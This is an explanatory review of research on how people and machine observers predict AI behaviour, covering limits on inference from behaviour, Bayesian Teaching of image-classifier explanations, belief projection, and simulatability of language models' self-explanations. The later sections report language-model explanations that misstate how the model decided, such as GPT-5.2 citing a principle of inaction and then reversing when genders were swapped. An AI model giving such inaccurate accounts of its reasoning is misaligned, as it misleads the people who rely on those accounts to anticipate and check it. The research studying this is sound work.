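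Jha and colleagues report that ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than the other methods they tested, and that it predicted people's actions in a grid game about as well as other people did. But people could reach the same accuracy without using programs. In one of the two main test environments, the agents were also hand-written programs, which suits a method that looks for programs. It is plausible that observers think in routines, but these results mainly show that treating behaviour as routines helps predict it.

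### What behaviour alone can't settle

All these methods aim to prepare people for situations they haven't seen. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, proved limits on how far anyone could get, even with unlimited observations of the agent. They make these assumptions:

- The agent has a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model.
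- The agent is "grounded", which means that its beliefs about the results of each decision are correct in the environment where people have watched it.
- The observer sees the results of every available decision, including the utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

The observer doesn't see the world model. Now someone changes the environment by fixing a variable Z at the value z. The observer wants to rule out some decision b by showing that the agent must prefer another decision, a. In the simplest case, where the outcome Y is either good (1) or bad (0) and the agent has no other information about the situation, the agent's preference for a over b could be as low as

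P_a(Z = z, Y = 1) + P_b(Z = z, Y = 0) − 1

The first term is how often, before the change, Z had the value z and decision a turned out well. The second is how often Z had that value and b turned out badly. If the total is above zero, the observer can be sure the agent won't choose b. Otherwise, b is no worse than a in at least one world model that fits everything the observer has seen.

Bellot and colleagues apply this to an AI that chooses between two treatments. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. In the existing data, 40% of patients are already at that level. Treatment A works for all of them and treatment B for half. The observer still can't tell which treatment the AI will choose, even though A works better for these patients. The bound for preferring A is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, which leaves B possible, and the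 bound for preferring B is −0.8, which leaves A possible. This is because the other 60% of patients have never been at this blood pressure, and the AI's behaviour doesn't reveal what it believes would happen to them if the drug put them there.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help. If the treatments don't affect blood pressure, neither of the first two terms can be larger than the share of patients already at that level, so the total can be positive only if that share is above one half. If the share were 90%, the first term 0.8 and the second 0.5, the AI would have to prefer A by at least 0.3.

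These figures are for an AI whose beliefs match the data exactly. When Bellot and colleagues allowed a small error, the bounds loosened from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. They also proved that if an agent knows some part of its environment has changed but not how, an observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did before.

The limits are on what an observer can be certain of. A doctor who thinks that A works the same way in everyone, and that the AI has learned this, would predict A and might well be right, but the prediction would depend on the doctor's prior as well as the AI's behaviour.

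The driving study left out this source of error because Huang and colleagues assumed that the passenger was unsure only of the car's objective. Bellot and colleagues instead let the observer see the agent's utility but not its beliefs. A passenger who had learned the car's weights perfectly could still be wrong about what it would do on an icy road, because they wouldn't know how well it expects its brakes to work there. Bellot and colleagues also proved that observing an agent in several environments where its beliefs are accurate can tighten the bounds, so the passenger should see the car drive on ice if it has learned to do so.

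## An image classifier explained to people who expect it to agree with them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Given a photograph of a barn with a weathervane, one classifier answered "flagpole". Most people asked to predict its answer would say "barn", because they see a barn. People who know little about an AI expect it to judge as they would, which is known as belief projection. In Bayesian terms, this expectation is a prior, and an explanation has to shift it whenever the classifier will give a different answer from the person's.

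### Choosing an explanation by its effect on a learner

Huang and colleagues chose driving examples by simulating what a passenger would learn from them. Bayesian Teaching extends this approach to explanations of any kind. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define it by one equation:

P_teacher(x | T) = P_learner(T | x) × P(x) / sum over all candidates x′ of P_learner(T | x′) × P(x′)

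It has four parts:

- The target inference, T, is what the person should conclude, for example that the classifier will answer "flagpole".
- The explanation, x, is what the person sees, such as a few training images or a highlighted picture.
- The learner model, P_learner(T | x), gives the probability that someone who sees x will conclude T.
- The teacher model, P_teacher(x | T), gives the probability of choosing x to teach T.

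P(x) is a prior over explanations, which lets a designer favour ones that are short or easy to produce. Suppose three candidates would lead the learner to T with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. With equal priors, the teacher chooses them with probabilities of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the first candidate is also the longest and the designer halves its prior, these probabilities become 0.33, 0.44 and 0.22, so the teacher is now most likely to choose the second.

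A teacher could also always pick the top candidate. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on this, because if the learner model is slightly wrong, the teacher will keep choosing poor explanations. They argue that every method of explaining AI contains a learner model, whether or not its designers state one, and that a good learner model should include what people believe before they see the explanation.

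### Example images and highlighted pixels

*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs. It used the method to select whole images and pixels within an image.

For the barn photograph, the teacher picks two training images of barns and two of flagpoles. A simulated learner works out how well the photograph fits with each pair, then calculates

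P("flagpole" | examples) = fit with flagpoles / (fit with flagpoles + fit with barns)

If the fits were 0.06 and 0.02 (invented numbers), the result would be 0.75. About a hundred billion sets of four images are possible, so the researchers searched a sample of about a million. They counted a set as helpful if it led the simulated learner to the classifier's answer with probability above 0.8.

To select pixels, the program makes 1,000 random masks, each hiding different parts of the photograph. It runs the classifier on every masked version, records the probability of "flagpole", and averages the masks, weighting each by its probability. With only three masks, whose probabilities were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, a pixel visible only under the first two would score 1.4 / 1.5, or 0.93, and a pixel visible only under the third would score 0.1 / 1.5, or 0.07. The result is a saliency map, a picture of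 which pixels mattered to the classifier. Averaging is better than keeping the single best mask because that mask could show just one goldfish in a photograph of seven, which is enough for the label "goldfish".

Yang and colleagues state that this calculation is mathematically the same as RISE, an existing method for scoring how much each pixel contributes to a classification. The two differ only in how they generate the random masks. The equivalence supports their claim that Bayesian Teaching covers methods people already use, but it also shows how little the learner model needs to represent about a person. For masked photographs, the learner model is the classifier itself. For example images, it is the same network with a different final layer, and it starts with even odds on the two labels. Neither model includes belief projection, the expectation that the AI will agree with you, although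 the method is meant to correct it.

### Predictions with and without explanations

In the experiment, participants were told that a "robot" classified images and sometimes made mistakes. They saw 150 photographs and chose which of two labels the robot would give each one, without learning whether they were right. The robot was ResNet-50, which had labelled 50 of the photographs correctly and 100 incorrectly.

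The researchers varied whether participants saw the labels' real names or just "Category A" and "Category B". They also varied the example images (helpful, random or none) and the saliency maps (coloured, blurred or none). They left out the combinations with neither names nor examples, where participants could only have guessed, which left 15 conditions. They recruited 656 people on Mechanical Turk and excluded those who answered too fast, leaving 631.

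The main comparison was between 76 people who saw only the photograph and named labels, and 66 who also saw helpful examples and saliency maps. The table shows how often each group predicted the classifier's answer.

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Someone who recognised every picture and always assumed the classifier would agree with them would score 100%, 0% and 33%. People who saw no explanations were much closer to that pattern than to a perfect understanding of the classifier. Explanations improved people's predictions when the classifier was wrong, but those predictions were still less accurate than coin tosses.

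The overall improvement depends on the researchers' choice of photographs, two thirds of which the classifier got wrong. If the rates in the table held elsewhere, these explanations would improve people's predictions only for a classifier that was wrong more than about 36% of the time. For a classifier that was right 90% of the time, they would lower the accuracy of people's predictions from about 80% to 75%.

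The explanations may also have made people more suspicious of the classifier without helping them much to spot its errors. People who saw explanations predicted a mistake more often when the classifier had made one (44.0% against 32.5%), but also when it hadn't (21.1% against 14.7%). The odds that people predicted a mistake were 2.8 times as high when the classifier was wrong as when it was right without explanations, and 2.9 times as high with them. This is a rough calculation from group averages, but the study's regressions, which allow for differences between people, give nearly the same result. Explanations raised the log-odds of a correct prediction by 0.49 when the classifier was wrong and lowered them by 0.43 when it was right. So there is good evidence that explanations reduced belief projection, but weaker evidence that they helped people understand this particular classifier.

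Other results also point to projection. Seven raters had judged how familiar each pair of categories was. With more familiar pairs, participants predicted the classifier better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if they were reporting their own judgement. Saliency maps weakened this pattern.

Maps improved predictions of the classifier's errors but worsened predictions of its correct answers. When the classifier was right, people predicted it better with helpful examples than with random ones, but the difference was not significant when it was wrong. The researchers spread the "random" sets evenly from very misleading to very helpful, so part of the advantage of helpful examples may come from the harm done by misleading ones. Showing examples of any kind made no significant difference compared with showing none.

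The simulated learner's estimate of the examples' helpfulness predicted people's success when the classifier was right, but not when it was wrong (p = 0.89). One reason may be that the learner model leaves out projection, people's tendency to expect the classifier to agree with them, which misleads them when the classifier is wrong.

### Do people expect agreement or accuracy?

Someone who predicts that a classifier will label a photograph "barn" may expect it to agree with them, or may just expect it to be right. On easy photographs, both expectations lead to the same prediction, but the difference matters on hard ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people tend to overestimate AI agents' performance relative to their own, so someone who finds a picture hard might expect the AI to do better than they can.

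Questions without a right answer can separate the two explanations. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much to share. They then asked them to predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user, and paid a bonus for predictions close to the average choice of GPT-4o, a language model. Their model of a person's prediction is

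ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

ρ measures how far people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of the AI's real difference from people they anticipate. In an invented example, the average person invests 50 of 100 tokens, the AI invests 70 and you would invest 80. If ρ = 0.3 and r = 0.2, you would predict that the AI will invest 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50 + 0.2 × (70 − 50) = 63 tokens. Someone who would invest only 20 would predict 45.

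He and colleagues found both kinds of error. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and each person's predictions were highly correlated with their own choices. A belief that the AI gets things right can't explain this, because the problems had no correct answers. People projected about as strongly onto other people as onto the AI, and He and colleagues found no evidence that those with more experience of generative AI projected much less.

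Projection can be rational, because it makes sense to use your own judgement when it's the only clue you have. Whether people reason in a Bayesian way depends on how they respond to another clue.

### How a person might read a saliency map

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed that people read a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. If the highlighted area looks like what they would point to for "flagpole", they shift towards thinking that the classifier said "flagpole". As an equation,

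P(label | map, image) = p(map | label, image) × P(label | image) / sum over both labels of the same product

The prior, P(label | image), is what the person expects the classifier to say without an explanation, which according to the theory is their own judgement. The likelihood is

p(map | label, image) = λ × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

This form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard's law of generalisation, according to which people's tendency to treat two things alike falls roughly exponentially as they become less similar. Similarity here is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. It is calculated by multiplying the maps pixel by pixel, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of each map's sum of squares.

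Here is the barn photograph again, reduced to three patches with invented values:

| Patch | Saliency map | Person's map for "barn" | Person's map for "flagpole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weathervane | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Roof | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Walls | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The saliency map has a similarity of 0.32 to the person's map for "barn" and 0.89 to their map for "flagpole". With λ = 5, it is about 18 times as likely under "flagpole" as under "barn". If the person started with a probability of 0.2 for "flagpole", the posterior is 0.2 × 18 / (0.2 × 18 + 0.8), or about 0.82. The posterior would be 0.31 with λ = 1 and 0.99 with λ = 10. λ sets how much a given difference in similarity counts, much as beta does for differences in cost.

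On this account, the same map can persuade one person but not another, because they start from different priors or would have highlighted different things. *See What I Mean?* (2025) describes a rival model of how people understand explanations, which treats understandability as an inherent property of the explanation. That makes it easier to score explanations without knowing who will read them, but it can't account for differences between readers unless the model also includes something about the reader. The rival model does this by including domain knowledge.

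### The test, and what each part of the theory contributed

Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Forty-one people predicted its answers without an explanation, and the share who chose each label served as the prior for that photograph. Another 46 people made the same predictions with a saliency map. To estimate the maps people would have drawn themselves, the researchers asked separate groups to outline the relevant regions, 65 people for the true label and 72 for the alternative, and averaged the drawings. They fitted only λ to the predictions.

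The drawings are a weak point. The researchers excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label, even after relaxing the exclusion rule they had set in advance, though both rules gave similar results. The instructions also differed, as people were told to enclose the object for the true label but to enclose what they thought the robot had attended to for the alternative.

Without a map, people expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time. With maps, their accuracy in predicting the classifier rose from 33% to 47% on photographs it got wrong, and fell from 86% to 83% on photographs it got right. The odds ratio, calculated as before, rose from about 3.0 to 4.3, so these maps did help people tell errors from correct answers.

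The theory reproduced this pattern without any information about which answers were errors. It predicted a gain of 12 points on errors and a loss of 2 on correct answers; the actual changes were a gain of 14 and a loss of 3. Across photographs, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's answers. However, the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the prior alone might have produced much of the correlation. If nearly everyone calls a photograph a barn without a map, many people will probably still answer "barn" when shown the map.

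Removing parts of the theory and seeing how much worse the predictions get is more informative. Yang and colleagues compared the full version with three others, each time predicting one photograph after fitting λ to the other 88. The last column is an estimate based on their figures for how much the maps changed people's accuracy, which was an average of 8 points with a standard deviation of 17 across photographs.

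| Version | Added squared error | p | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full theory | – | – | 15 |
| Pixel-by-pixel distance instead of similarity | 0.005 | 0.02 | 16 |
| Prior only, ignoring the map | 0.014 | 0.006 | 19 |
| Similarity without a steady fall-off | 0.015 | 0.003 | 19 |

The map part of the theory therefore reduces the typical error from about 19 points to 15. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, because each photograph's figures come from only 41 and 46 people.

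The version in the bottom row is a weak baseline. Its likelihood is symmetrical, so a perfect match with a person's own map counts for no more than a complete mismatch. Outperforming it shows that closer matches persuade people more, but a linear decline might do as well as the exponential one.

The comparison omits a model that would be harder to beat, in which any map, whatever it highlights, lowers the share of people choosing the true label by about 10 points, the average drop in the data. By a rough calculation, this model would remove about 0.01 of the prior-only version's squared error, which is most of the 0.014 that the full theory removes. Such general suspicion can't explain why the maps changed people's answers so much more on errors than on correct classifications, whereas the theory can. Still, the direct evidence that people compare maps in the proposed way is weaker than a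 correlation of 0.86 suggests.

### How far this shows Bayesian updating

The model's flexibility is not the main problem here. Fitting a single number to 89 photographs leaves little room for overfitting, and the researchers tested each prediction on a photograph they hadn't used for fitting.

The difficulty is that other accounts make the same predictions. If we take logarithms of the odds, the theory becomes

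new log-odds = old log-odds + λ × (similarity to one label's map − similarity to the other's)

This describes a Bayesian observer, but it also describes a person who starts with a guess and adjusts it in proportion to how well the map matches. Since the researchers chose λ to fit the answers, the experiment can't show whether people adjusted their guesses by the right amount. A group that overreacted to every map would just be fitted with a larger λ.

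The theory's fit doesn't test belief projection either. The researchers measured the prior by asking people which label they expected the classifier to give, so the theory would have fitted just as well if those expectations hadn't come from people's own beliefs.

The prior, the drawings and the final answers also came from different groups. The researchers never measured one participant's belief both before and after seeing a map, and each answer was a choice between two labels rather than a probability. As in the maze studies, the group's average could therefore look Bayesian even if no individual reasoned that way. For example, if 82% of the group answer "flagpole", most of them might have become certain after seeing the map while the rest ignored it.

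A better test would ask each person for a probability before and after seeing the map, and vary the prior while keeping the map the same. For example, researchers could tell half the participants that the classifier gets most pictures wrong. If people follow Bayes' rule, the map should add the same amount to their log-odds in both groups. If they use a rule of thumb such as "trust the picture", the map would add more in the group that started further from the answer the rule suggests.

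### People who ask questions, remember and take shortcuts

In Bayesian Teaching, the system selects the explanation and the learner passively receives it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest extending the framework to users who ask questions. A person checking the barn photograph might also want to see the map for "barn", and what they asked would depend on what they already believed.

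Participants in the 2022 experiment also saw just one map per photograph and got no feedback, and the theory treats each photograph separately. A real user who had seen several maps centred on small metal parts might begin to expect this of the classifier. But they might not, since *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

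The task was also narrow in that participants always chose between two labels, one of them correct. The equation uses only the difference between the two similarities, so a map that resembles neither of the person's own maps leaves their belief unchanged. A real person might decide that the classifier was using irrelevant parts of the image. The unknown-model hypothesis represents this kind of conclusion when a robot takes a detour, but the theory has no equivalent for the classifier.

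Similarity may also depend on how a map is displayed. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) studies how a map's display affects whether people think it captures an object, and treats that judgement as an important but incomplete part of how they use maps. The cosine formula does not account for colours or blurring, though the 2021 experiment found no significant difference between its coloured and blurred maps.

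Newer models drop the prior and posterior. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied predictions about tables of data, such as whether an AI would rate a wine as good from its acidity and alcohol content. They listened to 20 students thinking aloud, then modeled the strategies they heard and fitted the models to the answers of 335 people. In most of the models, a person remembers earlier cases and gives a new case the label of those that look most similar, with older memories fading.

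People's strategies depended on the explanation. When bars showed how strongly each feature favoured one label or the other, people mentally added up the bars. When the bars showed each feature's importance but not its direction, people split between several strategies. Depending on the dataset, 22% to 35% of sessions were best fitted by a strategy that ignored the explanation. A Bayesian learner model that assumes everyone takes in the explanation would be wrong about these people, even if it matched the group's average.

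The evidence for CoAX also has weaknesses. Rawshan and colleagues fitted both a strategy and its settings to sessions of only 18 answers, so the worry about flexibility applies much more strongly here than to fitting a single λ. Their models fitted people's answers more closely than standard machine-learning models did. But on a score that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), CoAX averaged 25.7 for the bars with a direction, against 21.3 for a small neural network. In the other conditions, CoAX did only slightly better.

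The strategy of adding up bars can also be consistent with Bayesian updating. CoAX treats the total as log-odds, and under Bayes' rule, someone who starts undecided and receives independent pieces of evidence should add the log-odds from each piece. So even if the strategy fits well, people may still be doing Bayesian updating, though the saliency-map experiment couldn't show that they were.

In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) also account for thinking time. Their model selects a strategy by weighing the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes. They tested it with 340 people, who predicted an AI's answers and tried to flip them by changing one feature. Explanations that gave each feature a weight helped most with wine, where the features had roughly linear effects, and decision rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects weren't linear. People found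 rules harder to recall than to read. Bayesian Teaching could allow for some of this by giving a lower prior probability to explanations that take long to work through, but the learner model in the image experiments doesn't include fatigue or forgetting.

Neither of the 2026 studies compared its model with a Bayesian one on the same answers, so for now the choice between the two kinds of model has to be based on experiments that used different materials. A designer who needs a learner model would do best to check its predictions on the intended users, including cases where it predicts that an explanation will mislead them.

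## Language models that explain their own answers

Researchers need a separate program to explain an image classifier's answer, but a language model can write its own explanation in ordinary sentences after answering a question. The explanation is easy to read, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, and nobody can observe that process well enough to check this directly. Researchers can more easily test the explanation's simulatability, which is whether it helps someone predict the model's other answers.

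The usual test has two phases. Suppose a language model reads a description of a patient and answers that he has heart disease. In the first phase, an observer sees the description and the answer, then predicts what the model would answer if the patient were younger. In the second, the observer reads the model's explanation of its original answer and predicts again. The researchers then ask the model about the younger patient and score both predictions.

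Doshi-Velez and Kim described simulatability as a way to evaluate explanations in 2017, and Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether people predicted a system better after seeing explanations than before. Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models that explain themselves, but measured accuracy only with the explanation, which leaves out what the observer could have predicted anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, compare the two accuracies and divide the difference by the largest improvement possible:

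normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the observer makes 30% fewer errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means the explanations misled the observer. Going from 0.90 to 0.93 also gives 0.30, although accuracy rises by only 3 points. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy without explanations is close to 1. For example, a drop from 0.98 to 0.97 gives a gain of −0.5.

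Simulatability is a coarse version of predictability because it scores only the observer's best guess. On a yes-or-no question, a prediction counts as right if the observer gave the model's actual answer any probability above one half. The table compares this score with explanatory gain, the logarithmic measure that Vasileiou and colleagues use for robot explanations.

| Observer's probability for the actual answer | Prediction | Explanatory gain (bits) |
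|---|---|---|
| Rises from 0.49 to 0.51 | Wrong, then right | 0.06 |
| Rises from 0.55 to 0.95 | Right both times | 0.79 |
| Falls from 0.95 to 0.55 | Right both times | −0.79 |

Simulatability gives full credit for a tiny change of belief in the top row and none for the large changes in the other two rows. Its advantage is that researchers only have to ask for a guess, not a probability.

### Results for 18 models

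Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave soon or whether a driverless car should swerve. They paired each question with a changed version, which for most of the datasets came from another real record that differed in no more than two details. They put the resulting 7,000 pairs to 18 language models. Five models, four of them also among the 18, served as machine observers, predicting the answers in place of people.

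On average, the explanations helped observers predict all 18 models. These are some of the results:

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 72.2% | 80.3% | 8.1 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% |
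| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 31% |

Results across all 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Normalizing can change how the models rank. Qwen 3 8B has a larger gain in points than Gemini 3 Flash but a smaller normalized gain, because observers predicted Gemini 3 Flash better to begin with. Larger Qwen models had higher gains, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

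Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because no observer can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible normalized gain by asking two models each question many times. The ceiling was 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so most of the shortfall from 100% has other causes.

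The averages also hide large differences between topics. The normalized gain was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about cars and pedestrians. Gemma 3 12B's explanations of its moral choices had a gain of −30%, so observers would have done better without them.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve, killing four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. An observer who relied on this explanation would have predicted that it would choose to continue again.

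Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. They found this in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the commercial models they list. If the count includes questions that all five observers would have got wrong anyway, the explanations caused fewer errors than these figures suggest. On the income questions, explanations were more often misleading when a person's education or occupation changed, and not when their sex, race or age did, which suggests that hiding social bias is not the main reason explanations mislead. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that models have trouble describing how they use the details that matter for the task.

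### Explanations written by another model

An explanation might help because it contains information the model has about itself, or only because it gives a sensible reason for the answer. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The last column of the table shows the second gain divided by the first.

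| Explained models | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

In all five families, a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations from another model that had reached the same answer, and the confidence intervals for the difference exclude zero. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other model's explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of what the observers learned was not private to the explained model.

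*Would This Change Your Answer?*, by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), casts further doubt on privileged knowledge. They had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, and edit the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

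Karvonen and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. They trained one copy of each model on data about its own behaviour and another on data about the other model's. If a model has privileged access to information about itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than the other model can after training on the same data, but neither did. This suggests that the advantage Mayne and colleagues found is fragile as well as small, though it doesn't directly contradict their result, since they studied written explanations by models without special training.

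The form of an explanation can matter much more than who wrote it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations that models wrote themselves with feature attributions, which pick out the most influential parts of a text. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, GPT-5 mini, predicted each model's answer to a changed question, which was another question about the same passage. The table gives the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, as a range across the three models.

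| Explanation shown to the observer | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The most influential sentence and its key word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The influential evidence, rewritten more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

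A plain template containing the right sentence was several times as useful as the model's own justification, and rewriting the evidence in better prose made it less useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its value again came from information about the passage. Llama's reasoning raised the observer's accuracy by 24 points in predicting Llama and by an average of 18 points in predicting the other two models. In one case, the reasoning included the observation that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, which any careful reader could also have noticed. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when that office opened.

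### What 28 people gained

All the observers so far have been machines, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 volunteers, all students and most of them frequent users of language models. The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. In one example, GPT-4 had answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the volunteers predicted whether it would say they could if they had the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

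The researchers changed the questions in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a set of follow-up questions, and the other four sets used particular kinds of edit. These are the participants' accuracies, with 100 judgements for each type of change in each phase:

| Type of change | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced by a related one | 76% | 80% |
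| Word such as "all" made weaker or stronger | 82% | 84% |
| Assumption reversed with an "if" clause | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Hong and Roth describe the overall rise as a modest but measurable gain, but they report no significance test. Two points on 700 judgements is a difference of 14 correct answers. If we treat all the judgements as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, which gives p = 0.44. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7, so the data are compatible with both no benefit and a benefit large enough to matter in practice.

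Participants apparently saw the same questions in both phases, which would allow a more sensitive test that counts only the predictions that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A net improvement of 14 would be significant if no more than about 50 predictions had changed in this way, say 32 for the better and 18 for the worse. Hong and Roth don't report how many changed in each direction. They note that the sample is small and gives little power to detect small effects.

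Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale when they were given explanations, while their accuracy rose only slightly. Simulatability doesn't take confidence into account, but a logarithmic score does. For illustration, we can assume that 3.21 means giving one's guess a probability of 65%, and 4.38 means 90%. We can then score each person by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to GPT-4's actual answer. The average score falls from −0.97 without explanations to −1.31 with them. Someone who always gave both answers 50% would score −1, so on these assumptions the explanations left people with worse beliefs than if they had considered both answers equally likely.

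The real conversion from ratings to probabilities is unknown. Everyone also made the predictions without explanations first, so familiarity may also have raised their confidence. Still, a person who becomes much more confident but hardly more accurate may stop checking the model's answers when they should keep checking them.

The participants' written reasons suggest why the explanations didn't help more. People predicted GPT-4's answers well when it had stated a criterion that also applied to the changed question, but had to guess when the new question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover. One participant noticed that the explanation relied on all the conditions being right, but couldn't tell what GPT-4 would answer if one changed. Others abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had nothing to do with the new answer.

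People's accuracy of 36% on reversed assumptions is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have had a consistent but wrong idea of what GPT-4 would do. They may have predicted what they themselves thought was true, which would fit belief projection. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models might be easier or harder to predict.

### Machine observers in place of people

Machine observers are faster and cheaper to test than people, and can make thousands of predictions in an afternoon. But in Hong and Roth's study, they appeared to benefit far more from explanations than people did. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker observer, gained about 31 percentage points on average, and GPT-4.1, the stronger one, gained about 15.

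These gains aren't comparable with the 2 points for people, because participants had to guess even when they had no idea, whereas the machines could decline to predict. Hong and Roth counted each refusal as a wrong answer. The next table shows how much this matters in one condition, where GPT-4 gave step-by-step explanations and also wrote the changed questions. The bottom row is recalculated with a coin toss in place of each refusal.

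| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it tried to predict | 57% → 91% | 77% → 92% |
| Accuracy when it made a prediction | 84% → 88% | 86% → 88% |
| Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | 48% → 81% | 66% → 81% |
| Accuracy with coin tosses for refusals | 69% → 85% | 78% → 85% |

Just over half of the apparent gain comes from the machines making predictions more often. When each refusal to predict is replaced with a coin toss, the gains fall from 33 points to 16 and from 15 points to 7. Both are still larger than the 1 point that people gained on GPT-4's questions, though people saw only a sample of those questions.

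A machine observer could stand in for people even if it were more accurate, as long as the same questions were easy for both and the same explanations helped both. The evidence that machines meet this condition is weak. GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictions matched people's 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them, and GPT-4.1's matched about 57% of the time in both cases. If a machine is right 85% of the time and people 63%, and their errors are unrelated, they will still agree on about 59% of yes-or-no questions. We can therefore learn very little from the machines' predictions about which questions people will get wrong.

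#### Observers that answer the question themselves

A machine observer can also score well without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as a program that guesses someone's profession from a short biography. They chose the test texts so that the classifier was right on half of them, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%.

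Observers scored above 70% on several datasets when they knew only the task and the names of the labels, without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour. To reach 70%, an observer that predicts all the classifier's correct answers must also predict 40% of its errors. The most likely reason is that the observers were labelling the text themselves and making some of the same mistakes as the classifier, much as a person might expect an AI to agree with them.

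Adding explanations changed few predictions. One method explained the label "dentist" with terms such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", and another with "Dentistry" and "teeth". The second explanation is obviously better, but both methods averaged 0.712 on that set of professions. Explanations made more difference on a harder task with emotions that are easy to confuse, where the observers could rely less on their own answers.

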